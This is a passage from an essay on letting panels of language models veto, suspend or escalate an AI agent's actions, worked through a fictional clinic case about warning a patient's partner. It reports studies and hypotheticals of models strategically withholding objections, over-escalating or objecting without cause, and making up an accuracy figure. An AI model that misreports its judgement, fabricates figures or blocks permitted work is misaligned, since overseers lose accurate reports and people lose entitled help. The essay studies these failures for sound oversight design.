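| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

Industrial plants can accept some false alarms because a shutdown usually leaves the equipment in a safe state. The ILO Encyclopaedia's examples are cutting the power to a motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure. The international standard IEC 61508 classes a needless shutdown as a "safe failure".

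Needless shutdowns can still do harm. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) describes a system that shut itself down after a fault, as designed. The backup ran the same software and shut down too, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights. Ye warns that operators who see too many needless shutdowns stop trusting the system and may bypass it. A related standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns. A clinic could likewise set a maximum rate of false blocks.

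The clinic has no fully safe state, because the partner could catch the infection while the agent says nothing (W) or gives the patient 48 hours (P).

### Choosing a threshold for five models

Suppose five models err independently, and each objects to 70% of wrong actions and 10% of acceptable ones. If one objection is enough to block an action, the panel lets through only 0.2% of wrong actions (0.3⁵), because all five models must miss them. It also blocks 41% of acceptable actions (1 − 0.9⁵), because any one model can block them by mistake. The last two columns below assume 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are wrong.

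| Objections needed to block | False permissions | False blocks | Wrong actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 41.0% | 0.2 | 369 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.9% | 16 | 8 |

To choose a threshold, the clinic can look at what each step down prevents and what it adds. Lowering the threshold by one is worthwhile when:

cost of a false permission / cost of a false block > (false blocks added × share of actions that are acceptable) / (false permissions prevented × share of actions that are wrong)

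Requiring one objection instead of two to block an action prevents about 2.8 false permissions per 100 wrong actions but adds about 33 false blocks per 100 acceptable ones. Requiring two instead of three prevents about 13 false permissions and adds about 7 false blocks. If wrong and acceptable actions are equally common, two objections is therefore the best threshold when a false permission is between about 0.55 and 12 times as bad as a false block. Above that range, one objection is better than two, and below it, three is better than two.

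When only one proposed action in ten is wrong, the range shifts, and requiring two objections to block is best if a false permission is between about 5 and 104 times as bad as a false block. Letting any single model veto an action would then produce about 468 blocks per 1,000 actions, nearly four in five of them mistaken. Staff might soon start to override the vetoes, like the operators Ye describes. Adding models makes this worse, because ten such models would block 65% of acceptable actions if any one of them could veto.

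The table also assumes that the models miss different wrong actions. Suppose instead that none of them ever objects to a particular 10% of wrong actions, and that they behave as before on the rest. A single-objection veto then allows 10.2% of wrong actions (10% + 90% × 0.24%). Requiring two objections allows 12.8%, and requiring three allows 24.7%. No threshold can bring the figure below 10%, because no model objects to those actions.

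The blind spot also makes a stricter rule less worthwhile. Requiring one objection to block instead of two eliminated 92% of the remaining false permissions without the blind spot, but eliminates only 20% with it, and the change adds as many false blocks either way. A clinic that finds highly correlated errors on its panel would gain more from a different kind of judge than from a stricter rule.

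### A minority veto among 14 models

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a veto of this kind on programming feedback. They had 14 language models write comments to help high-school students fix their faulty Python programs, 366 in all. The same 14 models then labelled each comment valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

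Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias. They didn't establish its cause, but the difficulty of the task is a likely one. To reject a comment, a validator has to work out what the student intended, what the program actually does and whether the suggested fix would work. A validator that doesn't find the flaw will probably accept the comment. Overall accuracy hid the problem, because a validator that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

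Jain and colleagues then let a minority overrule the rest, rejecting a comment if at least four of the 14 validators called it invalid. They used this rule to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid, and compared the estimates with the experts' figures. The largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, versus 14.8 under a simple majority.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the veto. About 9.7% of the validators' answers were missing or unusable, and the majority rule in effect counted these against the comment. After Jain and colleagues repaired most of the gaps, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The veto's 2.8 also comes from the repaired data, so 4.8 is the fairer comparison. Gaps in the data hardly affected the veto, which is a practical advantage.

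The estimate can be close to correct even when individual verdicts are wrong. The veto rejected 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. At those rates, in every 1,000 comments it would wrongly reject about 42 valid ones and wrongly accept about 52 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel in an estimate of the overall share, but in a clinic, wrongly withholding one notice doesn't make up for wrongly sending another. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 validators, so even a veto that required only one objection would have let those through.

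Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four by checking it against the experts' labels, but the clinic has no such labels for its moral question. Jain and colleagues also leave open whether their methods would work on more subjective tasks.

Some panels include models that object too often. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether computer programs were correct. About 20% of the programs were faulty, but individual models rejected between 10.5% and 52.6% of all the programs. If each model had held a veto, the strictest alone would have blocked at least 41% of the correct programs. On moral questions, the weakest model in Mitsuyama and colleagues' study approved only one proposed action in six, so giving it a veto would have blocked the other five. The clinic should find out how often each model objects, and to what, before giving any of them a veto.

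### Voters who anticipate one another

The calculations so far assume that a model objects whenever it sees a problem. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a veto can backfire if voters think about when their vote will matter. Its example is a jury that must be unanimous to convict.

A juror whose own evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. If they are following their own evidence, all of it must point to guilt, and hers is probably misleading, so she votes to convict. But the other jurors can reason the same way, and then their votes reveal less about what they saw. In the resulting equilibrium, where no juror could do better by changing strategy alone, jurors who have seen evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict.

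The effect can be large even in a small group. Suppose that five jurors each have evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and that the jurors consider convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, then in equilibrium a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict 58% of the time.

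| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their own evidence | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, jurors anticipate one another | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Majority | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Unanimity now does worse than a majority on both errors. Enlarging the jury to twelve such jurors raises the share of innocent defendants convicted to 20.7%.

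A model on the clinic's panel could reason in the same way. If wrong and acceptable actions are equally common, then at the objection rates used earlier, an action that draws only one objection is about 12 times as likely to be acceptable as wrong. A model that took this into account and treated both errors as equally bad would withhold a lone objection. Requiring two objections to block an action removes this incentive, because an objection then matters only if exactly one other model also objects, and two objections make the action more likely to be wrong than acceptable.

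Experiments with people only partly support the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people making decisions like a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants did vote to convict against their own evidence. But contrary to the prediction, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

Later theory also narrows the claim. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can be the best strategy when jurors can communicate first or when a split jury leads to a mistrial, and that unanimity then outperforms every other rule. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity isn't generally inferior. A unanimity rule makes the verdict depend on the strongest evidence of innocence that any juror has, so it can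 work well if such evidence is sometimes strong enough to outweigh the other jurors' agreement.

It is unclear whether language models vote this way. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gives a model its preferences, the other ballots and the voting rule, then checks whether it misreports its preferences to get a better outcome. The paper reports no results for any model, and the test concerns conflicting preferences rather than a shared search for the truth.

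The argument depends on voters knowing the rule and drawing conclusions from how others vote. A model has little basis for doing this if it scores the clinic's options without seeing the other models' verdicts or being told how many objections block an action. The clinic should therefore keep the threshold out of the prompt. It could also run some past cases with the threshold included, to see whether the models object less often.

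### When blocking does more harm

Even honest vetoes favour the fallback, which is whatever happens when nobody acts. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, one of the available plans would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. Each game ran under two message conditions, giving 24 votes per rule. Majority rule passed 15 proposals, all of which left some group worse off, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped every group.

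The veto protected each group from being sacrificed, but in 22 of the 24 votes all three groups ended up with the fallback even though something better was available. Much of the problem was which plans were put to a vote. In all 60 games of a later experiment with a Qwen model, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that helped everyone, but the proposer offered one in only six. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. For the clinic, this is a reason to have P on the list before any model can block D, because without P a veto on D leaves only W.

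Each of Ali's representatives also spoke for the group that would bear the loss, which gave them a claim to a veto that the clinic's models lack. A patient who could veto D would be protecting their own confidentiality, but a model's veto protects the patient only if its judgement is sound. A mistaken veto would harm the partner, who has no veto.

There is a serious case for favouring inaction. Many people believe causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and people may also reasonably want an AI agent to do less on its own authority than a doctor would. But if the infection is serious and the partner is at immediate risk, staying silent may be worse than warning them.

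The clinic can reduce the bias by letting models object to any option, including W. Suppose a score below 50 counts as an objection. After the clinic's tests, models 4 and 5 object to D, models 1, 2 and 3 object to W, and none object to P. If one or two objections are enough to block an option, the panel blocks both D and W, and the agent gives the patient 48 hours. If it takes three, the panel blocks only W, and the clinic still has to choose between D and P. In another case the models might block every option, so the clinic would need a default action.

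### What should count as a veto

A veto that a model can use for any reason is the easiest kind to run and can catch problems that nobody foresaw. But it also lets a mistake block an option, as when the clinic's original veto blocked D because of a wrong guess and a misread instruction. This kind of veto should therefore apply only to verdicts that have been through the clinic's tests of facts and wording.

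Under a limited veto, a model can block an option only by citing a ground from a list, such as irreversible harm. Its other objections still count in the vote. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites an argument by Bouton and colleagues that majority rule with a separate veto is better than unanimity when voters sometimes have a private preference against one option. In the clinic, separating the veto from the vote would let models 4 and 5 vote against D without blocking it.

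The wording of the list affects which options a model can veto. On a loose reading, D always causes something irreversible, because nobody can recall a notice once the partner has read it. Some infections are irreversible too, so the same reading would let a model veto W and perhaps P. A better ground might be serious, irreversible physical harm, and the model would have to name the person at risk and the fact that makes the harm likely. Evidence that the partner has been violent would then justify vetoing D, while distress or a loss of trust in doctors could only lower D's score. If models 4 and 5 can't cite a ground on the list, D goes to the vote.

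Whether a limited veto does better depends on which objections it discourages. Suppose that having to cite a listed ground lowers each model's chance of objecting to a wrong action from 70% to 50%, and to an acceptable one from 10% to 1%. If the models still err independently and one objection is enough to block an action, the limited veto allows 3.1% of wrong actions and blocks 4.9% of acceptable ones. An unrestricted veto that requires two objections also allows 3.1% of wrong actions but blocks 8.1% of acceptable ones. If the chance of objecting to an acceptable action falls only to 2%, however, the limited veto blocks 9.6% of them and does worse than the unrestricted one. A gap in the list is also a risk because no model can veto an action that falls into it, although the action must still win the vote.

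The mildest power is to suspend an action until somebody reviews it. A mistaken objection then only delays the action and takes up some of the reviewer's time, so the clinic can set a lower threshold. The Airbus flight controls that Bishop describes use a related idea. Two different computers check each other and shut down if they disagree by too much. Another pair then takes over, because an aircraft can't just stop.

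Reviewers can still have more cases than they can handle. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, 468 would go to review if one objection were enough, and 170 if two were required. The clinic could reduce the work by first checking facts where a correction might change the outcome. A change in one model's verdict can do that only when the count is one vote from the threshold, which Shu calls a pivotal case. In Shu's main test, running some of a program's tests in the 16.2% of cases that were pivotal raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Relying on those tests alone gave 87.6%. If the clinic can look up the decisive fact, it may not need the models' votes on it.

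A review of D would hold back the notice while the 48 hours of P begin. If the partner is unlikely to be exposed during that time, a mistaken objection does little harm. If the patient and partner are going home together that evening, the reviewer has to answer within hours, or the suspension will have much the same effect as a veto.

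## Deferring and escalating

A suspended action has to wait for a decision. In the clinic, the decision could go to a doctor, the patient, the official responsible for the confidentiality policy, or a stronger AI model. Who should decide depends on why the panel is handing the case on.

### A better judge or a rightful one

The panel may defer because somebody else is more likely to be right. A doctor who treats an infection every week knows better than five language models how it spreads. The panel may also defer because the decision belongs to somebody else, whether or not they would decide well. Patients can refuse treatment against all medical advice, and proof that they often choose badly wouldn't give a panel the right to choose for them.

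Because of this difference, the clinic should replace the doctor's estimate of the risk if a more accurate one is available, but it shouldn't let a wiser stranger decide for the patient. Telling the partner now (D) is a harder case because the patient and the partner both have a claim, so the choice falls to whoever is responsible for the clinic's policy, such as its senior doctor. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents in general. The agent checks each action against its organisation's rules, then proceeds, corrects the action or refers it upwards, as an employee would refer a decision beyond their authority to a manager.

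Deference to a better judge can be total or partial. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that a reliable AI system's answer should replace a person's own reasons, on the grounds that someone who mixes in their own weaker judgement will be wrong more often. Lange objects that a good record can make people assume the system has already considered everything they know. He prefers to treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others, and not to defer when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person knows something the system probably didn't consider.

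A split panel of comparable models always meets the third condition. A doctor might reasonably accept one model's answer about infection risk, but has much less reason to accept it after learning that the other models disagree.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between peers, who are equally likely to be right about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) takes the best-known example from David Christensen, in which friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. On the conciliatory position, or Equal Weight View, each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Someone with 0.7 credence in a claim who meets a peer with 0.3 should move to 0.5. Neither friend may dismiss the other merely for disagreeing, but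 either may do so for an independent reason, such as knowing that the other has drunk too much wine.

On the steadfast position, a person can reasonably keep their original view when a peer disagrees. One defence is that they may have evidence they can't pass on, such as an experience or an insight. The usual reply is that the peer may have private evidence too. Thomas Kelly's defence is that if two people reason from the same evidence, the second person's opinion adds no new evidence, so counting it would count the same evidence twice. This argument fits models that all read the same case description. But a model can misread the evidence, and a peer's different reading is a sign that one of them has.

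A panel can use both positions. Suppose model 1 has 0.9 credence that D is right and model 4 has 0.2. If both moved to 0.55, the clinic would see two models that slightly favor D and would not know they had disagreed. It is better for each model to keep its sealed verdict and for the clinic to conciliate, by treating the panel as less likely to be right. The clinic can discount model 4 if it has a poor record or has misread the instruction, but not because it is in the minority.

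Many philosophers think something is wrong with taking a moral conclusion on trust, though few people object to taking a doctor's word on the medical facts and drawing a moral conclusion from them. Some doubt that anyone can identify moral experts. Others worry that a person who defers may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, answers that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* adds that moral realists, who think moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, should accept that such experts are possible.

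Even if moral experts exist, the clinic would have to identify one. The encyclopedia lists five signs of expertise: good arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, freedom from bias and a track record. A track record can only be judged against known answers, and the moral question has none. Agreement between models that make many of the same errors is weak support.

The worry about understanding applies mainly to the doctor who receives the panel's verdict. A doctor who tells the partner because three of five models said to can't explain the decision to the patient. The panel should therefore give the doctor considerations to weigh and leave the conclusion to the doctor.

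### When review is worth its cost

When the question is factual, the clinic can calculate whether to escalate. Let p be the chance that the panel is right and L the loss if it acts wrongly. Acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. A review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and any harm done by waiting. The reviewer is still wrong with probability e, so escalating has an expected loss of c + e × L. The panel should hand the case on when:

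(1 − p) × L > c + e × L

This is the same as p < 1 − e − c/L. With L = 100, c = 5 and e = 0.03, a review has an expected loss of 5 + 3 = 8, so the panel should act alone only if p is above 0.92.

| Situation | Act alone only if p is above |
|---|---|
| L = 100, c = 5, e = 0.03 | 0.92 |
| The reviewer never errs | 0.95 |
| The reviewer errs on 20% of such cases | 0.75 |
| Waiting does harm, so c = 15 | 0.82 |
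| A smaller loss, L = 20 | 0.72 |
| A larger loss, L = 1,000 | 0.965 |

Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above 1 − e. So if the only aim is to be right, a panel more reliable than the reviewer should keep the case whatever the stakes. When review is free, the rule becomes the one in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

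The reviewer's error rate must be measured on cases like the ones the panel escalates. A doctor who is wrong 3% of the time overall may be wrong far more often on those. The loss from a mistake also depends on the action. If the loss from wrongly giving the patient 48 hours (P) is 30 instead of 100, the panel can choose P without escalating once p is above about 0.80.

The best source for p is a record of similar cases, grouped by how the models voted. Overall accuracy overstates p when the vote is split. In the encyclopedia's example, two equally good maths students usually agree, but when their answers differ, each is right only 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. Even a unanimous vote may not raise p to 0.92, since Kohli's nine models were right on only 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed.

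A short record can also mislead. If the panel was right in 48 of 50 similar cases, the obvious estimate of its accuracy is 96%, but a cautious estimate (the lower limit at 90% confidence) is just under 90%. If it was right in 480 of 500 cases, the cautious estimate rises above 94%.

In a dispute about values, it is unclear what p would measure. It could be the chance that the verdict is morally correct, but the clinic has no set of known correct answers from which to estimate that. It could be the chance that the senior doctor would agree, which the clinic can measure, but then the doctor is right by definition and e is zero. Or it could be the chance that most people would agree, which measures popularity. The clinic can't use a report of "p = 0.8" unless the panel specifies which of these it means.

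Escalation then has to be justified by accountability instead. It passes the question to a person with the authority to settle it, and the people affected can ask that person to explain the decision and answer for it. A model can explain a decision, but it can't lose its licence or owe the partner an apology. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people want this kind of accountability when something goes morally wrong.

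So a serious value dispute should go to the responsible person even if the panel would score well on some measure of accuracy. Minor disputes don't need to be escalated, because that person can settle them in advance with a standing policy.

### How models decide to escalate

The clinic could let the models decide when to ask for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Each model also received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

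That figure ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those two would probably escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. Size and model family didn't predict the result. In 66% of comparisons without the hint, models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

Telling a model the costs helped mainly when it also reasoned at length. When an error cost four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62% of the time by default, 64% when told the costs, and 79% when it was told the costs and reasoned at length. After the researchers trained it to work out the expected cost, it was almost always right. But when they removed the hint about accuracy, the trained model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%, so it still needs a reliable estimate of accuracy.

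DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, which the researchers consider appropriate for questions with no objectively correct answer. Some of these models also escalated most ordinary tasks, so their results reveal little about whether they treat ethical questions differently. Qwen3.5-9B's results are more informative, because it tended to act on ordinary tasks once accuracy passed about 56%, but escalated the dilemmas 68% of the time even though it predicted people's choices with 61% accuracy. That looks like extra caution about moral cases. Such caution is of limited use to the clinic, because a model that escalates nearly every dilemma doesn't help to pick out the ones that most need a person.

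*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency. It asked people and nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When flipping a coin was also an option, people used it across most of the scenarios, while models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models in both studies.

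The two results suggest that a model's caution depends heavily on which alternative to deciding it is offered. They don't strictly conflict, since a coin leaves the choice to chance and escalation gives it to a person. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on people's decisions, including the coin flips, but this didn't fix the problem. The models became indecisive more often, but over 60% of their indecisive answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person hadn't.

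The clinic should therefore apply its escalation rule outside the models and treat a model's request for a human as one more trigger. Some triggers don't need an estimate of p. For example, *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests a rule that runs a case in two equivalent wordings and sends it to review if the resulting actions differ.

### Passing the case to a stronger model first

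Before involving a person, a system can try a more capable model. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes one that does so when several small models give answers that differ in meaning. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a human as the last step. Their system minimises a total risk:

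risk = chance of an uncorrected error + weighted computing cost + weighted chance of asking a human

The last weight is 0.1, so asking a human counts as a tenth of an error. The system adjusts its thresholds as it learns the right answers to the questions it hands over. Its accumulated risk was lower than either model's alone on three of four sets of exam questions. It showed no clear gain on the fourth, which had US medical board questions and where its confidence estimates were poor.

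The method assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. In the clinic case, a stronger model could therefore help work out how the infection spreads, but on the moral question it would mostly add a sixth opinion.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe a system in which models choose the better of two texts, with a guarantee based on human judgements rather than a correct answer. The user sets a target, such as agreeing with most human judges 90% of the time. To measure confidence, the system has a model imitate several annotators, using a few examples of each one's choices, and checks how far the imitations agree. It then uses about 500 human-labelled cases to find the lowest confidence at which a cautious estimate of the error rate is at most 10%. Cases below that level go to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

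In 1,000 trials on summaries of online posts, the system met the 90% target 90.8% of the time, as designed. It gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, although it also held in a test where the texts came from unfamiliar AI models. It applies to the average over many cases, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The guarantee is of agreement with a majority of people, which could give the clinic useful evidence about what patients would accept, though not about what is right.

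### What goes wrong after a handover

The most obvious failure is escalating too many cases. At the rate in that test, a clinic with 50 cases a day would send about 22 to a person, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take five and a half hours. Signs of overload are longer waits and less time spent on each case. The clinic can rank the queue by the loss a review is expected to prevent, (1 − p − e) × L. With e = 0.03, a case with p = 0.9 and L = 100 scores 7 and one with p = 0.6 and L = 10 scores 3.7, so the case with the larger L should go first even though the panel is surer about it.

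Reviewers may also approve whatever they receive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without examining them and keep authority in name only. When a reviewer approves a case unread, any error the panel made remains. If a reviewer approves half the cases unread and each review still costs 5, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.92 to 0.87. If the reviewer approves 90% unread, it falls to 0.47, so asking is worthwhile only when the panel is more likely to be wrong than right. Warning signs include an approval rate near 100% and decisions made in less time than it takes to read the case. The clinic can check for unread approvals by occasionally including an old case with a known mistake.

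Showing the reviewer the models' reasons as well as their verdicts may not help. The paper on prediction markets cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that good reasons made a language model's moral advice no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. It is safer for the reviewer to read the facts and record a first view before seeing the panel's verdicts.

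Then there is the problem that reviewers disagree too, and most of all on the cases a panel is likely to send them. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five copies of a model judge 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset, each with instructions to emphasise a different concern, such as harm or free expression. They compared the copies' verdicts and written reasons with how much human annotators had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

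| Models' reasons | Models' verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least four of five agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | At least four of five agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most where the models gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. The clinic's remaining split looks much like this, since the models accept the same facts but weigh them differently. Wawer and Chudziak suggest using both the pattern and the size of the disagreement to decide what to escalate. They caution that annotators may also disagree because a comment is unclear, and they haven't tested the method with professional moderators. Jung and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in chat answers. Where their system gave no verdict, an average of 81.5% of people sided with the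 majority, compared with 90.2% where it gave one.

If 70% of the clinic's doctors would choose P and 30% would choose D, two doctors picked at random would agree only 58% of the time, and the patient's treatment would depend on who was on duty. To detect this, the clinic can give some cases to two doctors separately. If they often disagree, adding reviewers won't settle the matter, and the people responsible for the policy should decide how to handle that kind of case.

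Delay can determine the outcome of a case before anyone reads it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests models on scenarios, such as a chemical spill, in which acting and waiting for a human both have consequences. The clinic should separately count cases whose deadline passes before the doctor opens them, because its records may otherwise list them as reviewed.

A handover can also hide dissent. The message "the panel recommends P" is accurate on the mean scores but leaves out that three of the five models put D first. Models tend to lose minority views even without a summary. In the kidney study's choices without a coin, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. One test is to ask reviewers afterwards for the strongest objection to what they approved. If they can't name one, the handover probably didn't include it.

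### What the handover should contain

The reviewer first needs to know what the question is, when the answer is due and what will happen if none comes. The question should ask for a specific decision, such as "Should we tell the partner before the 48 hours are up?", because "Please review" may lead the reviewer to simply approve. The question should also make clear whether the panel lacks a fact, an interpretation of the policy or the authority to choose, since who needs to answer may depend on which is missing.

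The facts come next, in the wording the models read, with any unconfirmed ones marked. The reviewer should record a first view and then see each model's sealed verdict, any later change and its cause, and the strongest objection to each remaining option in a model's original wording. Full transcripts can be available on request. The reviewer should be free to choose an option not on the list, and should sign the decision with a short reason that the clinic could give to the patient.

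### Choosing the default action

While the agent waits for a reviewer, its default action is in effect the decision, so the clinic should choose that default as carefully as it would a final action.

The choice depends mainly on whether the agent can undo the action and whether serious harm could come before the reviewer answers:

| | Harm is unlikely before the answer | Harm is likely before the answer |
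|---|---|---|
| The agent can undo the action | Wait, or take the step if it helps the reviewer | Take the protective step now and tell the reviewer |
| The agent can't undo the action | Wait | Call someone who can answer in time, and meanwhile take any smaller step that reduces the harm |

The case in the bottom right cell is the hardest, because the effects of waiting may be irreversible too. If nobody can answer in time, the agent should follow an instruction that a responsible person wrote beforehand for that kind of case. The instruction might be to act if the harm from waiting is grave enough. Caution alone doesn't justify withholding a warning until somebody has confirmed the danger.

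P is a reasonable default in the clinic because it leaves the other options open, unlike D, and gives the patient a reason to act, unlike saying nothing (W). The reviewer needs a shorter deadline if the couple will be together that night.

### The clinic case from start to finish

The patient refuses to tell the partner at 3 p.m. and will be home by 7. The clinic's policy, in this fictional case, lets the agent act when the models agree but reserves disputed disclosures for the senior doctor. The agent makes its checks in this order:

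1. **Start the default.** It tells the patient that the 48 hours have begun, offers help with telling the partner, and sets 6 p.m. as the deadline for any review.

2. **Check who is entitled to decide.** If the patient agreed to tell the partner at once, or the policy settled the matter, the panel would have nothing to do. Neither is true, so the agent continues.

3. **Collect sealed verdicts.** It asks each model several times, with the wording and the order of options varied. Three models put D first and two put P first.

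4. **Correct the facts and the instruction.** The agent adds that the notice won't name the patient and that the policy permits all three options. Models 4 and 5 raise their scores for D to 40 and 35.

5. **Apply the formula to any factual dispute.** The models still disagree about how easily the infection spreads within two days. On such questions the panel has been right 90% of the time, which is below 0.92, so the agent asks the duty doctor. The doctor says the risk is low if the couple take precautions. The agent adds this to the description and collects new sealed verdicts, which are almost the same.

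6. **Exchange reasons once.** All five models now favour P, but fresh copies that see the arguments without the votes split three to two again. The agent keeps the sealed verdicts.

7. **Remove options and check vetoes.** Every model scores W below P, so W goes. No model can name a serious physical harm that D would cause, so D stays.

8. **Ask whether the remaining split matters.** D and P lead to different actions, and the dispute between them is now about values, so the agent doesn't use the formula. P's higher mean score doesn't settle it either, because the policy reserves the choice for the senior doctor.

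9. **Hand the case on.** At 3:40 p.m. the senior doctor receives the first four rows below, and the rest after recording a first view.

| Part of the handover | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we tell the partner today, or let the 48 hours run? The panel disagrees about values, and the policy reserves the choice for you. |
| Deadline and default | Please answer by 6 p.m. The 48 hours are already running, and nobody has told the partner. |
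| Confirmed facts | The patient has refused once. The notice would not name the patient. The risk over two days is low with precautions. |
| Unconfirmed facts | The patient may not take precautions tonight. The one-in-three chance that the patient will tell the partner is a guess. |
| Sealed verdicts | Three models put D first, one of them only narrowly. Two put P first by a wide margin. |
| Changes | Two models raised D after corrections. All five chose P after discussion, but fresh copies did not. |
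| Strongest objection to D | It breaks a confidence before the patient has had a real chance to act. |
| Strongest objection to P | It leaves the partner at risk for two days without a choice in the matter. |

The doctor can check the unconfirmed facts before choosing. A phone call could establish whether the patient will take precautions tonight, and the doctor might allow the 48 hours only if they will. If the doctor hasn't opened the case by 5 p.m., the agent calls the deputy so that somebody can still decide before the patient gets home.
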